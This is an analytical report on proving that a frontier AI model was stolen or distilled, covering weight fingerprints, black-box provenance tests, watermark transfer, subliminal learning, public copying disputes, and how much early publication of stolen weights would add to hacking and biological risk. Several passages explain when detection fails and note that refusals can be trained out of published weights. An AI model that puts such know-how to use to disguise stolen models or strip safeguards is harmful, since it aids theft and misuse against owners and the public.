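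Ritch tested Spanner on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models that the creators of a rival test, AWM, had assembled. With each test set to flag at most 1 percent of the unrelated pairs, AWM caught all 60 related pairs, Spanner 58, HuRef 52, the plain cosine 26 and REEF 18. AWM had the advantage that its own creators chose the pairs, and it only works on models with the same vocabulary.

One of Spanner's two misses was probably a mistake in the benchmark, because the parent it lists doesn't match the supposed descendant's documentation. The other was the smallest Llama 3.2 model, which Meta had pruned heavily and then trained for a long time by distillation. Spanner measured almost a right angle between this model and its parent. But the older test by Zhu and colleagues had traced the model's layers to the same parent. A careful owner would therefore use more than one test.

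Zhang and Goldstein's method, which they revised in February 2026, shows how little similarity is enough. They compare the tables of numbers that represent words in the two models, after finding the reordering that lines them up best. The p-value is approximately:

p = d! · e^(−t²/2)

Here d is the number of values that represent each word, and t measures how well the tables line up, with a maximum of d. The factor d! corrects for the number of possible orders, because trying so many would make some agreement likely by luck. If d is 4,096 and the tables line up a tenth as well as they could, t is about 410 and p is below 10⁻²³⁰⁰⁰.

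Nearly all the models in these experiments had 72 billion parameters or fewer, while a stolen frontier model might have trillions. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) warns that weight comparisons can be expensive for very large models and usually work poorly after distillation or merging. The cost shouldn't stop a company that could afford to train the model, especially since some tests need only a few of its layers. Merging is a more serious problem, though several of the newer tests can detect some merged models.

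### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

Public disputes over copied models have depended on other evidence as well as weight comparisons. On May 29, 2024, two Stanford undergraduates, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, released a model called Llama3-V with Mustafa Aljadery of the University of Southern California. They said it could be trained for under $500 and performed about as well as the best American models that could read images.

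People soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from the Chinese start-up ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub posted a long list of similarities, according to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*.

The most telling evidence was that Llama3-V shared MiniCPM's obscure ability to read the Tsinghua Bamboo Strips, texts from China's Warring States period that researchers had scanned and annotated by hand. Landian News' *Stanford Undergrads Apologize Amid Accusations of AI Research Plagiarism* reports that MiniCPM's developers confirmed this. A team with a budget of $500 was unlikely to have gathered the scans and annotations independently.

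Sharma and Garg admitted that their design was "very similar" to MiniCPM's and apologised. According to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*, Sharma said that Aljadery had written the code and had not answered when they asked him for the training code and proof that the work was original. The dispute ended within days. The two students had little to gain by prolonging it, but a company that had received weights from an intelligence service would have strong reasons to keep denying that it had them.

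### Pangu and Qwen

Huawei denied a similar accusation, and the dispute was never clearly resolved. On June 30, 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built it from Qwen-2.5 14B, one of Alibaba's open models. The group said Huawei had used upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a larger one by copying parts of it into several "experts" and training them further.

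The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), uses a simple statistic. It calculates the standard deviation of four tables of attention weights in each layer, which measures how widely the weights in each table vary. Plotted across the layers, these values form four curves for each model. Pangu's curves correlated with Qwen's at 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models in the paper scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

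Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on July 5 that it had developed Pangu Pro MoE on Huawei's own chips and had used other developers' open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). It also denied having further trained another company's model, according to The Decoder. Borrowed code alone wouldn't normally give two models the same weights.

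The statistic is far from conclusive. It reduces billions of weights to four curves with one point per layer, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Similar designs and training methods might also produce similar curves. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, not far below the score for Pangu. To explain why the two models used different vocabularies, they also had to guess that Huawei had started again with random numbers for the words that didn't match.

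The method still has some value. Yoon and colleagues found closely matching curves for another Qwen model that Alibaba had openly made by upcycling. Zhang and Goldstein later tried the statistic on a benchmark of models with known origins. It identified 99.2 percent of the related pairs with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, better than either HuRef or REEF. These results make the match with Pangu suspicious, but a 1 percent false alarm rate is far higher than the best tests allow.

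The accusers and their supporters were hard to check. The analyst claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, and the analysis later disappeared from GitHub. The anonymous writer who claimed to have worked on Pangu supported the accusation, but outsiders couldn't confirm the writer's job or motives.

Both models are public, so anyone with the skill and a suitable computer can check the two sides' claims with a better test, such as the one that pairs units.

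### Proving a match when the original is secret

If the stolen model was closed, outsiders couldn't compare its weights with the published ones, because they wouldn't have the owner's copy. The owner could release its weights to prove its case, but that would give everyone the full model. If it kept them secret, outsiders would have to take the word of a company with a commercial interest in the answer.

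The owner could cheat by downloading the published model, training it a little and presenting the result as the stolen original. The tests would find a match, and most don't show which model came first. A company accused of theft could raise this possibility even if the owner were telling the truth.

A neutral examiner could privately compare the owner's weights with the published ones. In software disputes, courts already let experts inspect secret source code under orders not to disclose it, and they could do the same with weights. But the owner would be reluctant to let its most valuable file leave its premises, so the examiner would probably have to work there. China would also be unlikely to accept a finding from an examiner chosen by an American court.

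The owner could make cheating much harder by publishing a cryptographic commitment as soon as it finished training. This is a short code that a program calculates from the weights and a secret random number. The code reveals nothing useful about the weights, but in practice nobody can later produce different weights that match it. If the owner published the code before the suspicious model came out, the owner could show an examiner which weights it held on that date. The software is ordinary and cheap, but the owner would need to publish a code for every version that a thief might take.

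A commitment doesn't show that the published model came from those weights. Zeng and colleagues designed a zero-knowledge proof for this purpose, which is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner would first commit to its weights. It would then calculate HuRef's similarity score between its model and the public one, and prove that it had done the calculation correctly on the committed weights. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights.

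Zeng and colleagues also suggest that developers publish a picture in advance to identify each model. A program turns HuRef's measurements into an image of a dog, and related models yield similar dogs. The picture comes with its own zero-knowledge proof, so a developer can't choose whichever image suits it. Publishing the picture avoids releasing the measurements, which might reveal details of a secret model.

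The scheme is a research design, and the quality of its evidence depends on HuRef. For a lightly altered copy, a proven score of 0.99 would be very persuasive. If the model had been trained further as heavily as Llemma, the owner might only be able to prove a score of about 0.2, which would convince few people. Cryptographers could in principle build a similar proof around a stronger test, but that test would have to pair thousands of units in every layer, which takes far more computation than comparing a few tables.

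If the owner privately matched its weights to a published model, it would have evidence to take to the US Commerce Department and a reason to search its network for intruders, even without public proof.

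## Could the origin still be shown after distillation or heavy retraining?

The owner could often show that a suspect model had learned from the owner's model, but would struggle to show that a stolen copy was involved. Comparing weights doesn't help if the suspect model was distilled, and the owner can't compare them at all if a company retrains the stolen weights and sells only access to the resulting model. In both cases, the owner has to rely mainly on the suspect model's output. That output would show much the same traces if the company had instead collected the original model's answers through ordinary accounts, as American developers already accuse Chinese companies of doing.

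### Comparing answers

A model derived from another usually continues a sentence much as its parent would. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, used this similarity to build a test that needs only black-box access. They give both models the same short random prompts and count how often the first token of the answer matches. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete the same way.

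Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the test needs control models that are known not to be the parent. Suppose the suspect agrees with the owner's model on 45 percent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40 percent. A standard formula compares the two rates:

z = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √[2μ(1 − μ) / T]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two rates, μ is their average and T is the number of prompts. In this example z is 3.9, and chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 20,000 tries. With 100 prompts, the same gap would be very weak evidence. The suspect must agree with the owner's model significantly more often than with every control.

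Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Using 3,000 prompts, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of its matches were correct. When they checked for one particular parent, as an owner would, almost none of the matches were false.

More prompts also made the test pick up fainter resemblances between unrelated models, so a smaller share of its matches were correct. The choice of controls matters too. With only four random controls, more than nine in ten matches were false on the more varied of two benchmarks. An owner would want other frontier models as controls, but there are few.

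Nikolić and colleagues did not try to catch developers who deliberately disguise a model. *Stemma* (2026), a newer black-box test, also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to avoid detection. A company that knew its weights were stolen might well try to disguise the model.

### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that separately trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. They therefore chose to use the order in which a model saw its training documents, because two models wouldn't share that order by coincidence.

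Developers usually shuffle these documents, and models remember the later ones slightly better. The owner can measure how probable the suspect finds each document, then check whether the later ones score higher. An unrelated model should show no such pattern, because its developer used a different order. The test calculates the rank correlation ρ between probability and position for n documents, and converts it into:

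t = ρ√[(n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)]

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but there are many documents. With a correlation of 0.01 across a million documents, the t-statistic is 10, and the probability of such a result by chance is below 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on 41 models that other developers had built from Pythia and OLMo, whose training data is public. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The three weakest results came from small models that further training had badly damaged. The test also suggested that one popular Pythia model was mislabelled. It was supposedly trained on data without duplicates, but had apparently been trained on the version that still contained them.

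The owner can run the test on a model that returns only text by estimating the probabilities from the model's answers. To convince outsiders, the owner would have to disclose some training data, perhaps only the order of the Wikipedia articles. A dishonest owner could study the suspect model first and then invent a matching order. To rule this out, the owner should publish a cryptographic commitment to the real order in advance, as it could for its weights.

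These experiments used models built from the original weights, not distilled students. A student is trained only on text generated by the owner's model, where the order of the training data leaves a very faint trace. The researchers needed at least several hundred thousand tokens of text generated by a Pythia model to begin finding that trace consistently. A strong result would therefore suggest that the suspect model inherited weights rather than being produced by ordinary distillation. Someone would need to test this inference on distilled models before relying on it in an accusation.

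### Watermarks that pass into a student

The owner has a better chance of detecting distillation if it watermarks its model's answers. Software normally picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A watermark makes that choice depend on a secret key and the few tokens before it. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices follow the pattern the key produces.

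Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a trace of the watermark. Their watermark used a key to select a quarter of the vocabulary at each step and made those tokens more likely. A model not trained on such text should produce about 25,000 favoured tokens in 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 137. If a model trained on it produced 25,700, the probability of a count at least that high arising by chance would be less than one in a million, even though no single paragraph would look odd.

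In their main experiment, the researchers used Llama 2 to generate 100,000 instructions with answers, then trained a student model, the older LLaMA, on various mixtures of watermarked and unmarked text. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the watermark at a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. With access only to the student's answers, they needed about 10 percent. If they knew which watermarked answers the student's developer had received, 1 percent was enough in both cases.

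*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sensitive test for models that the owner can prompt but not inspect. The test calculates how a small reference model's weights would have to change to make the suspect's answers more likely. It does the same for text that the owner's model wrote with the real watermark key and with 999 decoy keys, and removes the changes that ordinary unmarked models have in common. If the suspect's answers match the real key better than every decoy, the p-value is 0.001.

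The researchers distilled 1,200 student models from one DeepSeek model for each of three versions of the watermark, using 24 designs. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the new test detected 79 percent of students when the watermark depended on one previous token and 45 percent when it depended on three. The older method detected 29 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. Many of the students that the new test missed had learned little from the teacher.

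The results depend heavily on what the student learned and how it was trained afterwards. With the three-token version, the test did no better than chance when 10 percent or less of the training text carried the watermark. It also worked poorly outside the subject of the training text, and students that had learned mathematics from the teacher showed almost no trace of the watermark in ordinary conversation. The watermark was still detectable after reinforcement learning, but further training on unmarked text could hide it from a test that saw only the student's answers. A test with access to the weights and the original training text still found it in most of those students. A company that published a distilled model's weights would therefore make the watermark easier to find.

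Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026 to comply with European law. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark as a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Chang and colleagues tested SynthID among other methods, and detected at least 78 percent of the student models trained on text watermarked with it, at the same strict false alarm rate. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists older models, including Opus 3, as well as new ones.

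However, much of the text Chinese companies allegedly collected is probably unmarked. The 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba took place from May to July, before the watermark was announced. Computer code, one of the most valuable things to distil, also carries a weaker watermark than prose because it allows less choice of words.

### Recognising a teacher's style

Without a watermark, the owner has to look for traits that a student model picked up from its teacher by accident. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from a fixed list of candidates. Shared words and phrases were unreliable evidence. Patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech worked better, because students tended to copy the patterns their teacher used often. But the method only works if the real teacher is on the list, and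 an owner with several similar models would also need to know which of them had taught the student.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, used a more direct comparison. They trained some small models on a teacher's written reasoning and others only on correct answers, then measured how well each predicted the teacher's reasoning. The results gave baselines for distilled and independent suspects. The test identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02, but the study was preliminary and used one teacher. At that level, an owner that checked 100 independent models would expect about two false alarms. The owner would also have to train comparison models good enough to stand in for a frontier suspect, which could be expensive.

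### Subliminal learning

Students can also pick up traits that seem unrelated to their training text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained another copy of the same model on the numbers, and that copy also began to prefer owls. They called this subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result with various animals in a Qwen model.

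Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurred mainly when teacher and student had started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A preference for owls slightly shifts the values a model calculates internally, which affects even its choice of random-looking numbers. A copy of the model can imitate those choices by learning the same shift. In a different model, the shift that corresponds to owls has different side effects, so the numbers teach it little about owls.

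The boundary is less sharp than this suggests. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tried many combinations of small models and training settings. They counted the students that preferred the animal more than every comparison student taught by an unbiased teacher. The last column gives those students' median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

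| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

In principle, the owner could use this to test for shared ancestry by giving its own model an odd preference, having that model write lists of numbers, and training the suspect model on them. If the suspect picked up the preference far more strongly than unrelated models did, the two probably had closely related weights. This test is inferred from the experiments and is not an established method, and nobody knows its error rate for frontier models.

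It might also be hard to repeat. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on the training settings and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect while training all the weights, but in a much smaller model. If the suspect's weights were public, it would be better for the owner to compare them directly with its own. The idea would be most useful against a company that kept its weights private but let customers pay to train the model further.

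### Why a model's name proves little

A single line of instructions can set a model's name, so the name alone does not prove copying, though people often treat it as proof when a Chinese model calls itself Claude or ChatGPT. In their experiments, Nief and colleagues gave a Qwen model instructions that began "You are Claude, created by Anthropic".

A model can also pick up the wrong name from its training data without anyone intending it. The web contains more and more AI-written text, so one model may end up learning from another, as *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) points out. Sander and colleagues mention another route, in which people hired to write training examples secretly use ChatGPT.

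Suppose a model built on stolen Claude weights has an 80 percent chance of sometimes calling itself Claude, and a model built without them has a 40 percent chance. Hearing the name would only double the odds of theft. If the owner had thought theft 1 percent likely beforehand, it should now think it about 2 percent likely. A model that uses the name its company gave it is also only weak evidence against theft, since a company can easily teach a stolen model to do that.

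### Stolen copy or ordinary account?

Even a perfect test for distillation would show only that one model had learned from another's answers. A stolen copy gives much the same answers as the original on its owner's servers, so the owner would need evidence of how the company got the answers to tell theft from ordinary distillation.

A watermark could provide some evidence of whether a student model learned from a stolen copy or through the owner's service. The software that picks each token adds the watermark, so a thief who ran a stolen copy without the owner's key would produce unmarked text. Chang and colleagues trained 50 student models on unmarked text from the same teacher, and their test flagged none of them. So if a student carries the watermark, at least some of its training text probably came through the owner's service. If a student had clearly learned from Claude but carried no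 watermark, that would be consistent with theft, but also with a company collecting older text or training its model further until the trace was too faint to find. A company that used both fake accounts and a stolen copy would have a watermarked model that looked like ordinary distillation.

Traces of an unreleased model would be more incriminating than traces of a public one, since outsiders normally can't query it. The owner could run its tests against each internal version and see which one the suspect model resembled most. But an unreleased model may be closely related to a public one, or may have helped to train it, and the two could leave almost identical traces in a student. Obscure knowledge that only the unreleased model had would be clearer evidence, like the bamboo strips that exposed Llama3-V. A distilled student would pick up that knowledge only if the company had happened to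 query the stolen model about it.

Timing could support the same argument. If the suspect model came out before customers could use the model it resembled, access through a public account couldn't explain the resemblance. The owner would still have to rule out contractors, testers and business partners with early access, as the Mythos Preview incident showed.

The owner's access logs are most useful for showing that a company did use accounts. If the owner kept the answers it sent to suspicious customers, it could check whether the student model had learned from them, and Sander and colleagues' results suggest that this would show up even if those answers were a small share of the training data. It's harder to prove that a company didn't use accounts, because a lack of matching traffic might mean either that it had a stolen copy or that it had spread its questions across resellers and accounts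 the owner never connected to it.

The best evidence would probably come from people and computers rather than from the model. An engineer could describe the government server that answered the company's queries, or foreign spies could intercept a message about it. Signs of an intruder in the owner's network could show that someone had copied the weights. Evidence like this could also identify who stole them and who received them, but a government might refuse to publish it to avoid exposing its source.

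### How deniable each form of transfer would be

The table assumes that the owner has only the released model to work with, and no informant or record of the break-in.

| What the company received and released | What the owner could probably show | Explanation the company could still offer |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, lightly retrained and published | The model descends from the owner's weights | Someone else stole the file |
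| Full weights, retrained and available only through an API | The model behaves like a derivative | Distillation, or similar training data |
| Answers from a sealed copy, used to train its own model | The model learned from the owner's model | Ordinary accounts |
| Training data written by the service | The model learned from the owner's model | Transcripts bought from a reseller |
| Advice about how to train a model | Nothing | Its own research |

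The first explanation is weak if the owner never released the weights, because the company would still have to say where it got them. The second is the least certain, because a strong match with the order of the owner's training data might rule out distillation. The company's staff might sincerely believe the fourth, which would make the company's denial more convincing.

Using a sealed copy would also let a company that was caught admit only to ordinary distillation, which many of its competitors allegedly practise and which Washington has so far punished lightly. The owner might be unable to prove anything worse.

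## How much would publication add to what anyone can already download?

Publishing a stolen copy of a model already on sale would probably add little, because open-weight developers are only a few months behind and the company publishing it would need about that long to prepare a release. A model its owner had kept private could reach the public several months early. People who could neither steal nor build such a model would gain the most.

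### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far open models lag in 2026 range from about three months to ten. Epoch AI measures the lag by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a similar index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, uses the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen.

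Two other estimates cover only hacking. They are *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI.

| Source | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 3 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May | 4 |
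| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI | Hacking, July | 4–7 |
| Barry | Hacking, October | 6–7 |

Private benchmarks show the longest lag, probably because developers of open models tune them to tests whose questions are public. Epoch AI mentions this as a reason its own estimate may be too low. Its staff also gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks, while open models struggled even with those.

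The lag also depends on the date of the comparison. It is shortest on the day an open model's weights come out, then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the company published the weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. Epoch AI averages over every day in its period, so its figure includes the lag that builds up between releases.

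Epoch AI also defines catching up fairly generously, treating an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model scores significantly higher. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher would raise the average lag from four months to six.

In hacking, the lag depends on the kind of task. AISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models four months older on short, separate exercises. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

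The lag also changes over time. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap in general ability was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

Four months for general ability and seven for hacking seem reasonable middle estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones, though the private benchmarks suggest that four may be too low. All these comparisons use closed models that people outside the lab could test. Labs may have had equally good models for months before that, so open models are probably further behind the best existing models than the table suggests.

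### How many months early would the public get the model?

Suppose that an open model as good as the stolen one would normally appear L months after the owner finished the original. If the original was a months old when the service took it, and publication took another d months, then:

months gained = L − a − d

If the result is negative, an equally good open model is already out and the gain is zero.

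The examples below assume that the service takes a one-month-old model, and that the company then spends three months adapting it and one month preparing to publish. For a model already on sale, L is four months for general ability and seven for hacking. For an unreleased internal model, the examples assume that the owner would have waited six months before selling anything as good, which adds six months to L.

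The last two columns show the gain multiplied by the chance that the service passes on the weights and the chance that the company then publishes them. The low estimate uses a 20 percent chance of transfer and a 5 percent chance of publication, or 1 percent for both. The high estimate uses 60 and 30 percent, or 18 percent for both. All these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Stolen model | L | a | d | Months gained | Average gain, low odds | Average gain, high odds |
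|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sale, general ability | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 (−1) | 0 | 0 |
| On sale, hacking | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.6 days | 11 days |
| Internal, general ability | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 days | 27 days |
| Internal, hacking | 13 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2.4 days | 44 days |

The chance of publication affects the averages most because it differs sixfold between the low and high odds, while the chance of transfer differs threefold. Changing L from the general figure to the hacking figure raises the internal model's gain only from five months to eight.

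But any gain in general ability depends on how long the owner would have kept the model private. Without the six-month delay, the gain would fall from five months to zero.

A company in a hurry could publish much sooner. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights less than two weeks after launching it. If a company barely changed a stolen model and published it after one month, the public would get it two months early, even if the model was already on sale. But the owner could then recognise its weights much more easily, so a company that wanted to hide the theft would probably take longer.

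The averages combine very uneven outcomes. At the high odds, 18 thefts in 100 would each give the public an internal model five months early, and the other 82 would give it nothing. The high odds are probably too high for the most dangerous internal models, since a state would have more reason to keep those to itself.

Five months is a long time at the current pace of progress. In Mozilla's data, the length of the tasks closed models could handle doubled about every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model five months ahead could do tasks about 1.9 times as long (2^(5/5.5)).

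### What the public would actually receive

A derivative might be worse than the original. The average lag Epoch AI measured was four months, which corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its index, or about two weeks per point. If pruning or distillation lowered the stolen internal model's score by 4 points, the public would gain three months instead of five.

Some of the model's training to refuse dangerous requests might remain, but the owner's other safeguards would not. The company would also have to add political restrictions. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), an assessment of Chinese AI for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that Chinese rules require AI systems to refuse to generate content that "subverts state power". A company could follow those rules and still remove the model's refusals about weapons or hacking.

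A lightly altered American model might even refuse more than typical Chinese open models do. Remler cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. But anyone with the published weights could train those refusals away. AISI says its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". A stolen model would therefore mainly add ability, since the open models already available do little to stop misuse.

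That matters most for hacking, where open models have been further behind and Moonshot has begun to hold back some ability. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government study, tested models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best closed models gained the most serious kind of control in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

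Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). Mythos 5 dates from June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November. If an intelligence service had stolen Mythos 5 in July and a company had published it four months later, an open model about as good at hacking would have come out the same month. So restricting access to a model does not by itself keep its abilities from the public for long.

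A newer model would add more. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result reasonably indicates what people could do with stolen copies.

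If open developers held back hacking ability more thoroughly, L would grow and a stolen model would become a more important route to that ability. Rules that slow honest open releases therefore increase the harm that publishing a stolen model could do, which makes protecting closed models more important. This isn't a good argument against such rules, since they would also delay the honest releases, which are far more common.

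### Who could run it

Kimi K3, a published model of frontier size, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes and would need at least ten of Nvidia's H200 chips. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so running the model would realistically take at least two servers.

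At an assumed price of $35,000 per chip, the 16 chips would cost $560,000 before electricity or networking. Few individuals could pay that, but renting the two servers at an assumed $3 an hour per chip would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for a month of continuous use. Five hours would cost $240, though the renter would also need to know how to set up the model.

Most people would use a hosting firm that had already set up the model and charged by the token. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same amount of text cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A stolen model as large as Kimi K3 might cost more to run than DeepSeek's, but its hosts wouldn't have to recover training costs.

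A hosting firm can watch its customers and ban them, much as the original owner could. If the American government announced that the model was stolen, reputable firms would probably stop offering it. Criminals could still rent chips and run the model themselves, or find a less careful host, so mostly legitimate users would lose access.

Smaller versions would probably appear quickly, since anyone with enough computing power could distil the published model. These versions might run on a single chip or even a good laptop, but they would lose much of the original's ability, as the smallest distilled version of R1 did. Someone who can only run a small model would gain little from the theft.

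A published model also can't be recalled. Anthropic could cut off the contractors who misused Mythos Preview. If a company had published the weights on Hugging Face, the site could delete the page, but people who had downloaded the file could keep using it and pass it on. The owner also couldn't add better safeguards to those copies later. AISI calls this risk "persistent and irreversible".

### What small groups could do with it

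The state that stole the weights already has the model, so publication adds nothing to its abilities. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple way to compare what others would gain. The model assumes that each group has a steady chance of getting something equivalent by other means, such as theft, distillation or waiting for another company's release. On average, publication then adds:

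q · e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, t is the number of years after publication, and λ is the yearly rate at which members of the group would get an equivalent model without publication. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. λ is close to zero for casual attackers.

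Five months after publication, the formula gives sophisticated attackers 67 percent of q, defenders 75 percent and casual attackers nearly all of it. A foreign intelligence service might well have stolen or distilled an equivalent by then, but a teenager who wants to break into a company probably wouldn't have. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people with the fewest alternatives, including defenders as well as criminals.

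Commey assumed the rates rather than measuring them, and λ can't stay near zero for casual attackers if equally good open models keep arriving. Those attackers would get the full benefit of a stolen model only until the next such release, and L − a − d measures that gain. Commey also warns that the formula isn't enough to decide whether an open release is a good idea, because widespread casual misuse or irreversible losses might outweigh the benefit to defenders. In Commey's fuller model, each of four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions.

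Defenders would probably gain less from a stolen model than from an ordinary open one. A hospital or software company might avoid a model its lawyers thought was stolen, while criminals wouldn't care. If the stolen model came out five months early, defenders would also have five months less to prepare. AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as a chance for people with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

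Open models can already do serious hacking at prices a small group can afford. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human help (summarised in Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Since free models have already given criminals a good start, how much publication would add to hacking depends on how much better the stolen model is.

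The evidence is weaker for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This does not show that the models would provide such help, but a stolen copy would lack much of the protection the companies added in case they did.

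Sceptics reply that information was rarely the main obstacle. A would-be attacker also needs laboratory skill, equipment and materials, and downloading a model supplies none of these directly. RAND tested a narrower version of this argument in an exercise it published in 2024. Teams planned imaginary biological attacks with or without a chatbot, and the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were.

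Models have improved enormously since then, so the RAND result is weak evidence of what a stolen frontier model could do. AISI has since found that models outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and at diagnosing failed laboratory experiments. This weakens the argument about skill, because much of what a novice lacks is someone experienced to ask when things go wrong. It doesn't affect the argument about materials, and even good advice can't replace practice. A small group with some training and a laboratory would therefore probably gain more from a stolen model than a complete novice would.

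Remler would object to measuring the danger in months gained, because he thinks policymakers should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. He argues that a model that can carry out a cyberattack on its own is a threat even if a better one exists. That is a good reason to worry about open models, but how much a theft adds to the danger still depends on what else people could download.

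Under both approaches, the worst case is a stolen model that lets small groups cause some serious harm before any open model does. Five months' warning might then be enough to fix vulnerable software or tighten controls on dangerous materials, but early publication would take that time away.
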